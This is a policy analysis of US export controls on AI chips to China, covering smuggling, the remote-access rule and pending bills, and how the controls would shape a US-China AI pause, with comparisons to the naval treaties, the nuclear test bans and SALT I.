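The US Commerce Department imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and has since extended them, with some reversals. In the biggest reversal, Trump said after a 2025 summit with Xi Jinping that he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell models. His administration began considering applications one by one in January 2026, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Ya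 Libnan. The government takes 25 percent of each sale.

At first China bought hardly any licensed chips. eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) notes that Beijing had reportedly urged some companies to pause their purchases and use Chinese chips instead. In May, The Washington Times reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had testified that no sale was final and that Chinese policy was an obstacle. Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on October 25. In November it stopped shipping them and gave no reason. At about $31,000 each, the 2025 price of an H100, $2.4 billion buys about 77,000 chips, or 4 percent of a Chinese stock of two million.

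Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, because American rules restricted the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House voted 369 to 22 in January to close this loophole, but the Senate did not do the same. The Commerce Department then issued its own rule, which took effect on November 19. Its export bureau said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on shipping chips (BIS (2026)).

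According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million points of total processing performance, the department's measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 points each. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above that level have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the department sees a risk of diversion to China.

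The same rule formally cancelled most of a January 2025 regulation that would have controlled the export of some model weights. American export law is therefore becoming stricter about chips while dropping a control on finished models, whose export could close the capability gap in a day.

Congress may soon go further. On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding three bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes them:

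- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules.

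The measures will probably become law, because the sponsors now have Scott's approval, the last they needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Beijing had already denounced the measures in July, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

### How chips get through

Smuggling is common enough that Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, acknowledged it to senators on the day Scott gave his approval. In the largest case Anthropic cites, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

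But weak rules and careless checks have probably let through more computing power than smugglers have. RAND reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, produced about 3 million pieces of silicon for Huawei through a Chinese front company. This silicon gave China roughly the computing power of a million H100s. That is slightly more than ChinaTalk's later estimate for all chips made by Chinese companies, so many of China's "domestic" chips may have been made in Taiwan.

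Chinese companies also got around the controls legally. The 2022 rules set their limits badly, so Nvidia could keep selling slightly modified chips to China, and DeepSeek built its early success on them. News of planned limits on high-bandwidth memory leaked in July 2024, which gave Chinese companies until December to stockpile it. The largest loophole was renting computing power abroad, and ChinaTalk estimates that this supplies more than a third of the computing power Chinese companies use.

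If the new rule ended that access completely, the American advantage would rise from about 6 to 1 to about 10 to 1 on ChinaTalk's figures. Some of the chips would go to American customers instead. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Asian data centres are already approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones.

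### What the controls have done to Chinese laboratories

Chinese researchers say the shortage of chips is serious. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones. He added that serving customers used most of his company's compute. Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai, thought the real gap might be widening because American companies keep many models private. Speakers gave a Chinese company less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years.

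Lin's figure is much higher than Parrack's, which gives a leading American laboratory 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one. Lin may have been counting only the chips left for research after serving customers. If the true ratio for research is 10 to 1, the square-root rule would make American research about three times as fast as Chinese research, rather than 1.9 times, and the United States could slow down more than Parrack suggests.

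More recently, people familiar with Moonshot told reporters that the company, which usually releases a major model every six months, expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all access to foreign computing power. Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers, so its next model, Kimi K4, may not appear until the middle of 2027, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). Z.ai has also missed the planned November release of GLM-5.5. One source blamed American companies' improved defences against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

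These reports rely on unnamed sources, and Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete cut-off, which has not happened. Fewer releases also don't necessarily mean slower progress, since each model could improve by more. Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says matches models about three times its size. Even so, two leading Chinese companies now expect delays. Limits on copying and on chips are arriving together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to those delays.

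The main evidence against the controls is that Chinese models have stayed close to American ones. In July, nearly four years after the first rules, Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) still described the gap as narrowing. Supporters of the controls answer that the gap would be even smaller without them, which is plausible but hard to prove.

A better explanation is RAND's point that one frontier model uses only a fraction of a country's compute. Controls should therefore have little effect on the best Chinese model but a large effect on the number of Chinese laboratories at the frontier, the experiments they can run and the customers they can serve.

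### Four possible futures for the controls

Suppose again that a three-year pause begins with 18 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 2 million in China, and that the American stock doubles every nine months. Chinese factories add about a million a year, which is near Epoch AI's forecast. The export controls then decide how many foreign chips China adds:

- If Washington tightens the controls until nothing gets through, China adds none.
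- If the controls stay as leaky as they have been, China adds perhaps 3 million.
- If the controls fail because smuggling and rental grow quickly, China adds 11 million.
- If Washington relaxes the controls enough for China's stock to grow as fast as its own, China adds 27 million.

These are illustrations, not forecasts. The last two columns use Gan's equations to show how many months before its Chinese rival an American laboratory would finish building AI that surpasses human scientists in the race after the pause. They assume the American laboratory had 3.5 times its rival's compute at the start. A freeze in place that also banned copying might leave China six months of progress behind, while a common ceiling might let it catch up.

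| Controls | China's stock after three years | American to Chinese ratio | American margin if China is still behind | American margin if China has drawn level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightened | 5 million | 58 to 1 | 25 months | 20 months |
| Kept | 8 million | 36 to 1 | 18 months | 14 months |
| Failing | 16 million | 18 to 1 | 11 months | 8 months |
| Relaxed | 32 million | 9 to 1 | 6 months | 4 months |

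Export controls affect the American margin more than the type of pause does. If the controls stay in place, letting China catch up in models reduces the margin by four months. Relaxing the controls reduces it by 10 to 12 months.

### Why a freeze and export controls together lock China in

During a freeze in place, export controls would barely affect the capability gap. The treaty would already stop a Chinese company from training a larger model, however many chips it had, and controls would do little to slow research on better methods. The gap would depend mostly on how much China could copy.

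Export controls would matter when the freeze ended. Without them, China could accept second place for three years, buy chips throughout and restart in a much stronger position. Controls without a freeze would still let a Chinese company concentrate its scarce chips on one very large training run. With both, China could not use its chips for larger models during the pause or get the chips it would need afterwards. Its share of the two countries' chips would fall from a tenth to less than a thirtieth.

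Withdrawing from the treaty would not help China much either, because it would resume development with far fewer chips than the United States. China's complaint that a freeze would make its second place permanent is therefore strongest if the export controls continue. Tighter controls would strengthen the complaint further, and the United States is now tightening them while some American AI companies ask China to join a slowdown.

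### What controls do under a common ceiling

A common ceiling gives both countries the same right to train, but China also needs enough chips to use that right. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At that rate, a three-month training run would need about 120 H100s for every 10^24 FLOP, or somewhat more in practice because large clusters lose time to faults.

| Ceiling on a training run | H100s needed for three months | Share of a Chinese stock of 2 million |
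|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft | about 120 | almost nothing |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4 | 62,000 | 3 percent |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 620,000 | 31 percent |
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 6.2 million | three times the stock |

Under MIRI's ceiling, chip controls would have no practical effect on the size of Chinese training runs. A foreign data centre could stay below the new rule's threshold and still complete the largest permitted run for a Chinese customer in about two weeks. If the ceiling were set at Grok 4's level, several Chinese companies could reach it under any of the four futures. The capability gap could therefore close even if Washington kept or tightened the controls.

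A much higher ceiling would change that. China could reach 5 × 10^27 FLOP only by giving a large part of its national stock of chips to one project, and could not reach 5 × 10^28 in a reasonable time without many more chips. American negotiators who wanted to keep their country's lead could therefore offer an equal limit, knowing that China could not reach it. Chinese negotiators would have reason to ask for a low ceiling, or for enough chips to reach a high one.

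Export controls would also keep the two countries unequal in everything a ceiling on training doesn't cover. If the controls stayed as they are, China could have a model as good as the best American one by the end of three years, but only a thirty-sixth as many chips to run it on. It would also have far fewer chips for research when the pause ended.

### Relaxing the controls to win China's agreement

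Washington could offer China more chips in return for signing. Under a freeze in place, China would no longer fear being hopelessly behind when development resumes, though it would remain second in models until then. Under a common ceiling, China would have the same limits as the United States and, with more chips, a better chance of reaching them. The second offer is more attractive to Beijing but requires the United States to give up more.

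Parrack argues that the United States can slow down safely because of its chip advantage, so giving up chips would be a major concession. In the table, relaxing the controls keeps the ratio at 9 to 1 and forgoes only the growth that the United States could otherwise expect. A looser policy would reduce the existing advantage. If China bought enough chips to double its stock every seven months, the ratio would fall to about 4 to 1. The American margin after the restart would then be only about a month if the two countries had equally good models.

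A small relaxation of export controls would barely reduce the American lead. If Nvidia resumed licensed sales at the pace of its last full quarter, China would gain about 900,000 chips in three years and the ratio would be 32 to 1 instead of 36 to 1. China would have to import about thirty times that number to keep its stock growing as fast as America's. Washington could therefore bring back the H200 arrangement as a sign of good faith, but Beijing would know that it did little to narrow the gap. Beijing also discouraged such purchases earlier in the year, so it may not value them highly.

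The exchange is also lopsided, because China could leave the treaty and keep the chips. Renting China the chips would be safer for the United States. It could license data centres in third countries to serve Chinese customers, with treaty inspectors on site, and cut off access if China cheated. China would like this less because it could lose access, and might ask to buy some chips and rent others.

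Congress may soon make any such offer harder. If the AI Overwatch Act passes in its current form, a president could not offer China the Blackwell-class chips it most wants for 18 months without a change in the law, and Congress could object to licences for other chips.

### If the controls fail

If the controls failed, China would get chips without promising anything in return. A pause would also be harder to verify, because smuggled chips go undeclared. ChinaTalk estimates that about a quarter of the AI chips in China have been smuggled in. In the table's third case, China gains 11 million foreign chips, more than twice the 5 million it would otherwise have. If most of them were smuggled, a hidden programme could have more computing power than the declared one.

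Under a freeze in place, a secret programme using smuggled chips could train models larger than China's legal limit and close the capability gap without the United States knowing. Under a common ceiling, smuggled chips would help China reach the limit sooner, which is allowed, but could also help it exceed the limit. In both cases the United States would be relying on a smaller chip advantage than it thought it had.

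The measures that prevent chip smuggling would also help inspectors verify a pause. Location tracking under the Chip Security Act would show where chips were when a pause began and whether they moved. Nvidia announced in late November that it would require some foreign customers to install software that can track its processors for American audits. People who want a verifiable pause therefore have good reason to support enforcing export controls, even if they would eventually let China buy more chips. Beijing may see American tracking as spying, so a treaty would probably need to put the tracking under joint control.

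### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper on 2028 describes two futures without a pause. In the first, the United States closes the loopholes for smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking machines, and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028, and the lead is growing. In the second, the United States leaves the loopholes open or loosens export controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then gains ground by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply around the world.

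Anthropic would gain commercially from the first future, and it gives its range of 12 to 24 months as a judgment, without a calculation. But Moonshot's forecast allows a rough check. If Chinese laboratories start six months behind and their progress falls to half the American speed, the lag reaches 12 months after one year and 18 after two, which is within Anthropic's range. A slowdown that large would require a complete cut-off of foreign computing power and similar effects on other Chinese companies, so the range is reasonable for the first future but too optimistic for partial enforcement.

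A lead of that size would cover the year or two that Amodei wants for safety work. But the United States would not have it until 2028, and he warned in September 2026 of a possible disaster within a year.

A treaty to freeze both countries in place would be far worse for China if signed in 2028 than if signed now, because it would preserve an American lead of one or two years instead of four to eight months. Anthropic expects talks on safety to go best when the American lead is large. That may be true of talks on a common ceiling, which offers more to a country that is further behind, but it is hard to see why it would be true of talks on a freeze.

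### Threatening to throttle China

In October 2026 Simon Goldstein and Salib proposed that Washington be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, because they expect China to refuse permanent second place.

The threat of losing foreign trade in chips gives China more reason to accept a common ceiling on AI development. If it refused and was cut off, it might fall a year or two behind, whereas under the ceiling it could catch up. The worse it expects to do in an open race, the stronger this incentive becomes. The threat gives China much less reason to accept a freeze that holds each country at its current level, because it would be behind whether it signed or refused, and by refusing it would at least stay free to train larger models.

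For the threat to work, Washington must also promise to ease the pressure if China agrees. Amodei wants to keep the export controls while coordinating with Beijing, which would leave out that promise. Washington can also only threaten measures it hasn't already taken. With the remote-access rule in force and a Blackwell ban likely, it may soon have few chip measures left to threaten and would have to offer relief instead.

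A threat to restrict trade in general would be weaker than a threat to restrict chips. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* points out that China now depends less on the American market and has shown that it will withhold critical minerals and magnets. American companies need those materials, and China could also withhold them in response to a threat over chips.

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in The Cairo Review, raises a more basic objection. It argues that by treating AI as a contest to slow China down, Washington blocks any worldwide safety agreement, since none can work without China. Events have partly contradicted this, as the two governments agreed to AI talks in 2026 while the controls were in force. But neither has accepted a limit on its own development, and the essay may still be right that agreeing to one would take more trust than the controls allow.

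### Whether controls make China self-sufficient

Critics also argue that the controls will eventually defeat themselves. If Chinese companies can't buy American chips, they have to buy Chinese ones, and their money pays for better Chinese factories. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* finds that the 2022 controls "turbocharged China's technological self-reliance drive". The Cairo Review points to Huawei's effort to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China, and to American and allied suppliers' loss of Chinese sales that would have paid for research. Huang made a similar case for Nvidia, which had a commercial interest in continuing to sell.

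Anthropic replies that China would have tried to replace American chips anyway, because Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 programme and its national chip fund years before the controls. The company also cites a forecast that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia in 2027. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told senators that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

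Both sides are partly right. The controls have probably made Chinese companies more willing to use Huawei's chips and Beijing more willing to pay for them, but China hasn't yet produced enough chips to narrow the gap. Selling China more chips now might not reverse the effect. When Washington approved sales of the H200, Beijing told companies to hold back on buying it, which suggests that it wants independence even when it can buy American chips. Rhodium Group also doubts that the United States can keep China dependent on American technology, and an executive at a large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's own efforts.

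China's self-sufficiency in chips would matter little in a three-year pause, because even fast-growing Chinese factories could not replace the foreign chips that the controls keep out. In a pause that lasts well into the 2030s, it could decide whether the American lead lasts, and controls on chipmaking machines would then matter more than controls on chips. A government that expected a long pause could sell China a limited number of chips to reduce its grievance, while still restricting the machines China needs to make its own. Beijing would probably see this as an attempt to keep it dependent, and would want any long agreement to cover the machines too.

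## What earlier arms limits did to the leading power

Some American opponents of AI limits cite the history of arms control. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* warns that rivals could use limits on American companies to catch up, and notes that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also began with talks. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Germany cheated after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union cheated during the Cold War, and it expects China to cheat on any agreement too. Four sets of limits from the past century, each adopted while one country was ahead in some respect, show a more mixed record.

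### Battleships and the 5 to 5 to 3 ratio

After the First World War Britain had the largest navy, but the US Congress had approved the biggest naval programme in American history. In November 1921 the US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that everyone immediately stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), and he named the ships to scrap. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) counts 66 capital ships that the United States, Britain and Japan scrapped or cancelled as a result. The treaty stopped nearly all new construction for ten years and set long-term limits for the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922).

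The table's first row comes from Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012). The last row, on large cruisers, comes from Braisted's *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (1991).

| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital-ship tons given up | 771,000 | 591,000 | 415,000 |
| Capital-ship tons kept in 1922 | 500,650 | 580,450 | 301,320 |
| Long-term limit in tons | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
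| Large cruisers in 1927 | 2 laid down, 8 authorised | 13 building | 8 building or planned |

Adding the first two rows gives a rough idea of the fleets that the treaty prevented. The United States would have had about 1.27 million tons, Britain 1.17 million and Japan 0.72 million, or 56 percent of the American total. The treaty allowed Japan 60 percent, close to where it was already heading, but the United States gave up a future lead of about 9 percent over Britain. The lead it gave up was probably smaller in practice, because some of these ships were old and Congress might never have paid for all the new ones.

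Britain and Japan signed the Washington Naval Treaty partly because they expected to lose a naval race with the United States. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's chief delegate, thought his country couldn't compete with American shipbuilding. In return for accepting fewer battleships, Japan got an agreement that the three countries would not strengthen many of their Pacific bases. According to a U.S. Naval Institute history, an American fleet advancing on Japan would be weaker without bases on the way.

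The competition then moved to smaller ships. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could have. By 1927 the United States, which had won equality with Britain in battleships, was well behind in large cruisers. Congress responded by expanding the building programme, and by February 1929 the navy had 23 of them built, under construction or authorised.

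The treaty also favored aircraft carriers. Navies had used most of their battleship allowance but little of their carrier allowance, and each country could convert two capital ships into carriers instead of scrapping them. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, think these clauses played a significant part in the rise of the carrier.

A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited the smaller ships too. Japan was allowed almost 70 percent of American strength in these categories overall, but little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers. The United States agreed to finish its last heavy cruisers late, so Japan's ratio in that category would reach 72 percent in 1935 before falling again. Even so, the treaty split the Japanese navy. A gunman shot the prime minister who had pushed it through, and officers who opposed limits gradually drove out those who supported them.

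In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* described Japanese policy as the "discontinuance of the ratio system". Japan wanted a "common upper limit" for all three navies. The equivalent for AI would be a common ceiling instead of a proportional limit. The United States replied, in Hull (1934), *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, that countries with different defensive needs should have equal security, not equal armaments. Japan's delegates walked out of the final talks in January 1936.

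Historians and participants disagree about how much the treaties hurt the United States. Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote the best-known history of the navy in the Second World War, blamed them for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenceless. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, blamed Congress and the president for failing to build the ships that the treaties allowed. In 1936 the United States did not plan to reach the permitted strength until 1942, which supports Stimson on ships. Morison has a better case on bases, since the treaty did forbid the United States to strengthen them.

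Leaving the treaty did not help Japan for long. In the late 1930s Franklin Roosevelt ordered a fleet far larger than any Japan could build. Maurer and Maurer argue that Roosevelt's earlier restraint had encouraged Japan's militarists, while according to the U.S. Naval Institute's history, he expanded the navy almost from his first day in office. In both accounts, the United States had the greater capacity to build. But Japan had a head start, and its leaders attacked in 1941, before the new American ships could erase it. Prasad and Welch fear the same now-or-never pressure over Taiwan.

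### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States also led in nuclear weapons when it stopped testing them. In March 1958 a government panel under the physicist Hans Bethe expected the country to be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly all weight classes by the end of the year. The panel concluded that a ban would leave the United States with important technical advantages, according to documents collected in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain hurried through some last tests that autumn, then stopped testing, without inspectors, while they negotiated a treaty.

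On September 1, 1961, the Soviet Union began a series of more than 40 nuclear tests in two months, one of them equal to 58 million tons of TNT. In his address in the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), John F. Kennedy accused Moscow of preparing in secret for many months. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks, but it was not ready to test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet series began.

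Kennedy thought the Soviet Union had made "substantial gains" without achieving superiority. Its progress was mainly in large weapons. Before the moratorium, the United States had carried out 20 tests of a megaton or more and the Soviet Union 16. By the end of 1961, the Soviet total had risen to 30, while the American total was still 20. Test counts are only a loose guide to the quality of weapons, and Kennedy considered American technology unmatched in smaller weapons. Still, the American advantage had lasted through nearly three years of mutual restraint, then shrank within two months after the Soviet Union resumed testing first.

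Kennedy called this a deception, but six days after the tests resumed, American intelligence analysts judged in the U.S. State Department's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) that Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume first. The analysts thought the Soviets had prepared their test sites as a contingency and did not decide to use them until late July, under pressure from their military and to look tough in the crisis over Berlin.

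If the analysts were right, Soviet leaders may have intended to keep to the moratorium during most of the time it was in force. It banned test explosions but not preparations for them, so the Soviet Union could resume testing quickly once its leaders changed their minds. An AI pause that banned only training runs would have the same weakness.

Kennedy also argued that a free country can't keep its best scientists waiting for an experiment that may never happen. Yet in January 1963 he announced that he was postponing underground tests in Nevada and said the country was ready to resume testing at any time (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*). The country had finished a full test series only months earlier, and the teams were still together. Staying ready through a pause of several years would be harder, and American AI companies would have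 to do it while their researchers were free to take other jobs.

### The test ban and the Chinese bomb

The negotiators wanted to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026). Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on how the openness needed to prove compliance can also expose a country's vulnerabilities. China could have the same worry about AI, since inspectors who counted its chips would learn how far behind it was.

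In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It still allowed underground tests, which cost more, but the superpowers could easily afford them. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

Kennedy hoped the treaty would stop China from getting the bomb, or at least isolate Beijing. He had his negotiator sound out Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. China proposed instead that every country give up nuclear weapons completely, as its Ministry of Foreign Affairs recounts in *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. In August 1963 Moscow declared that China was not ready to produce nuclear arms "in any quantity", according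 to *China’s Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*, a press report in Papers Past.

China exploded its first atomic bomb on October 16, 1964, fourteen months after the Limited Test Ban Treaty was signed. In a statement that day (Wilson Center, 1964), it called the treaty "a big fraud" meant to protect the monopoly of three nuclear powers. China had not signed the treaty, so it was not bound by the ban, and it carried out another 22 tests in the atmosphere by 1980.

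The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognised as nuclear powers only those countries that had tested a weapon before 1967, and required all other members to forgo nuclear weapons. China denounced this treaty too as protecting a monopoly, although it had tested early enough to qualify. It joined in 1992 as a recognised nuclear power and kept its arsenal.

A Chinese official could conclude that China should catch up first and sign later. Maurer and Maurer expect Beijing to do this with nuclear weapons today, refusing real limits until its arsenal is close to America's. But China's tests still left its arsenal far smaller than those of the superpowers, which kept testing underground. The 1963 treaty could also work without China because its main purpose was to restrain the countries that already had the bomb. If China stayed outside an AI pause, however, the United States would stop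 while its only close rival continued.

### Missiles and warheads in 1972

By 1972, which country led in nuclear missiles depended on the measure. The Soviet Union had about 1,500 land-based intercontinental missiles and was adding some 200 a year, while the United States had stayed at 1,054 since 1967, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. But the United States had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. *SALT Treaties* puts it five years ahead of the Soviet Union in this technology, known as MIRV.

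The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It did not limit bombers or the number of warheads per missile, and the United States was ahead in both. According to the Aerospace Corporation's summary (2021), the agreement also left out mobile land-based missiles because the Soviet Union argued that a freeze should not apply to weapons that neither side yet had.

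American officials had reason to like these terms. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) explains that the United States had no plans for more land-based launchers, so it gave up nothing there, while the Soviet Union had to stop building. At a rate of 200 a year, the Soviet Union could have built 1,000 more in five years. Meanwhile, the new warheads would raise the total on America's Minuteman missiles from about 1,100 to about 2,100 without adding launchers.

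The American lead in warheads was temporary, because the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs in the mid-1970s and its larger missiles could carry more of them. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that in November 1974 the two countries agreed on an outline for the next treaty that would let each put multiple warheads on up to 1,320 of its 2,400 missiles and bombers. By then the growth in warheads had made the limit on launchers much less valuable.

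Gains in algorithmic efficiency are the closest equivalent in AI to adding warheads to a missile. Once the United States and the Soviet Union both had MIRVs, which put several warheads on one missile, the Soviet Union stood to gain more from them because its missiles in the 1970s were larger. The transformer similarly helped the largest training runs most, and under a freeze in place those runs would be American.

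### How far the comparison with AI holds

Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they show a fairly consistent pattern. While the limits lasted, they roughly preserved the balance in what negotiators had counted, and competition moved to cruisers, underground tests and warheads. A cap on training runs would probably push the United States and China towards better methods, more research compute and wider deployment. American negotiators should therefore pay as much attention to what a treaty leaves out as to the size of the cap.

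AI differs from all four cases because a model can be copied. A thief can run a stolen model on its own chips within a day. If Japan had stolen the plans for a battleship, it would still have needed steel, a shipyard and time to build one. The Washington treaty allowed for that time by letting a navy start a replacement three years before the old ship's retirement.

Bomb designs fall somewhere in between. In 1958 Dwight Eisenhower agreed to give Britain American design information, which helped persuade it to join the testing moratorium, but Britain still needed nuclear material and factories to use the information. Chips are more like battleships and models more like bomb designs, so a treaty is more likely to preserve a ratio of chips than a gap in models.

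Chips also have civilian uses, whereas battleships have almost none. In 1921 the British economy shrank by 9.7 percent, and its leaders were glad to stop paying for warships that earned nothing. An AI pause would cost companies revenue they expect from better models. The naval powers did face a small dual-use problem with merchant ships. Britain had five times as many large ones suitable for conversion to cruisers as the United States, and the treaty banned peacetime preparations to arm them, apart from strengthening their decks. An observer could see a gun on a merchant ship, but a chip can switch from serving customers to research without visible change. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which has analysed 128 arms control treaties, calls AI "comparatively invisible, extremely dual-use".

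AI capability is also harder to count than ships. Battleships were "easy to define and hard to hide", as 19FortyFive puts it, and navies still argued about them. In 1927 Britain revealed that it had not been measuring tonnage by the treaty's method. By that method, its capital ships came to about 604,000 tons, which made the real ratio between Britain, the United States and Japan closer to 6 to 5 to 3.

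Comparing different types of ship was harder still. When negotiators tried to weigh large cruisers against small ones, the American admiral Hilary Jones valued a 6-inch gun at 0.96 of an 8-inch gun. He thought a cruiser kept 60 percent of its value after twenty years, while the navy's General Board put the figure at 50 percent. A treaty that capped AI capability would need similar judgments about models whose measured lag can double depending on the test.

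Nuclear explosions can be detected from far away, but training runs produce no comparable signal. In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War thought that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions as small as five kilotons. American analysts then greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests, which made a full ban look harder to verify than it was. Their work was so secret that the error took years to find. Estimates of hidden chips could also be wrong, and secrecy would make those mistakes hard to correct.
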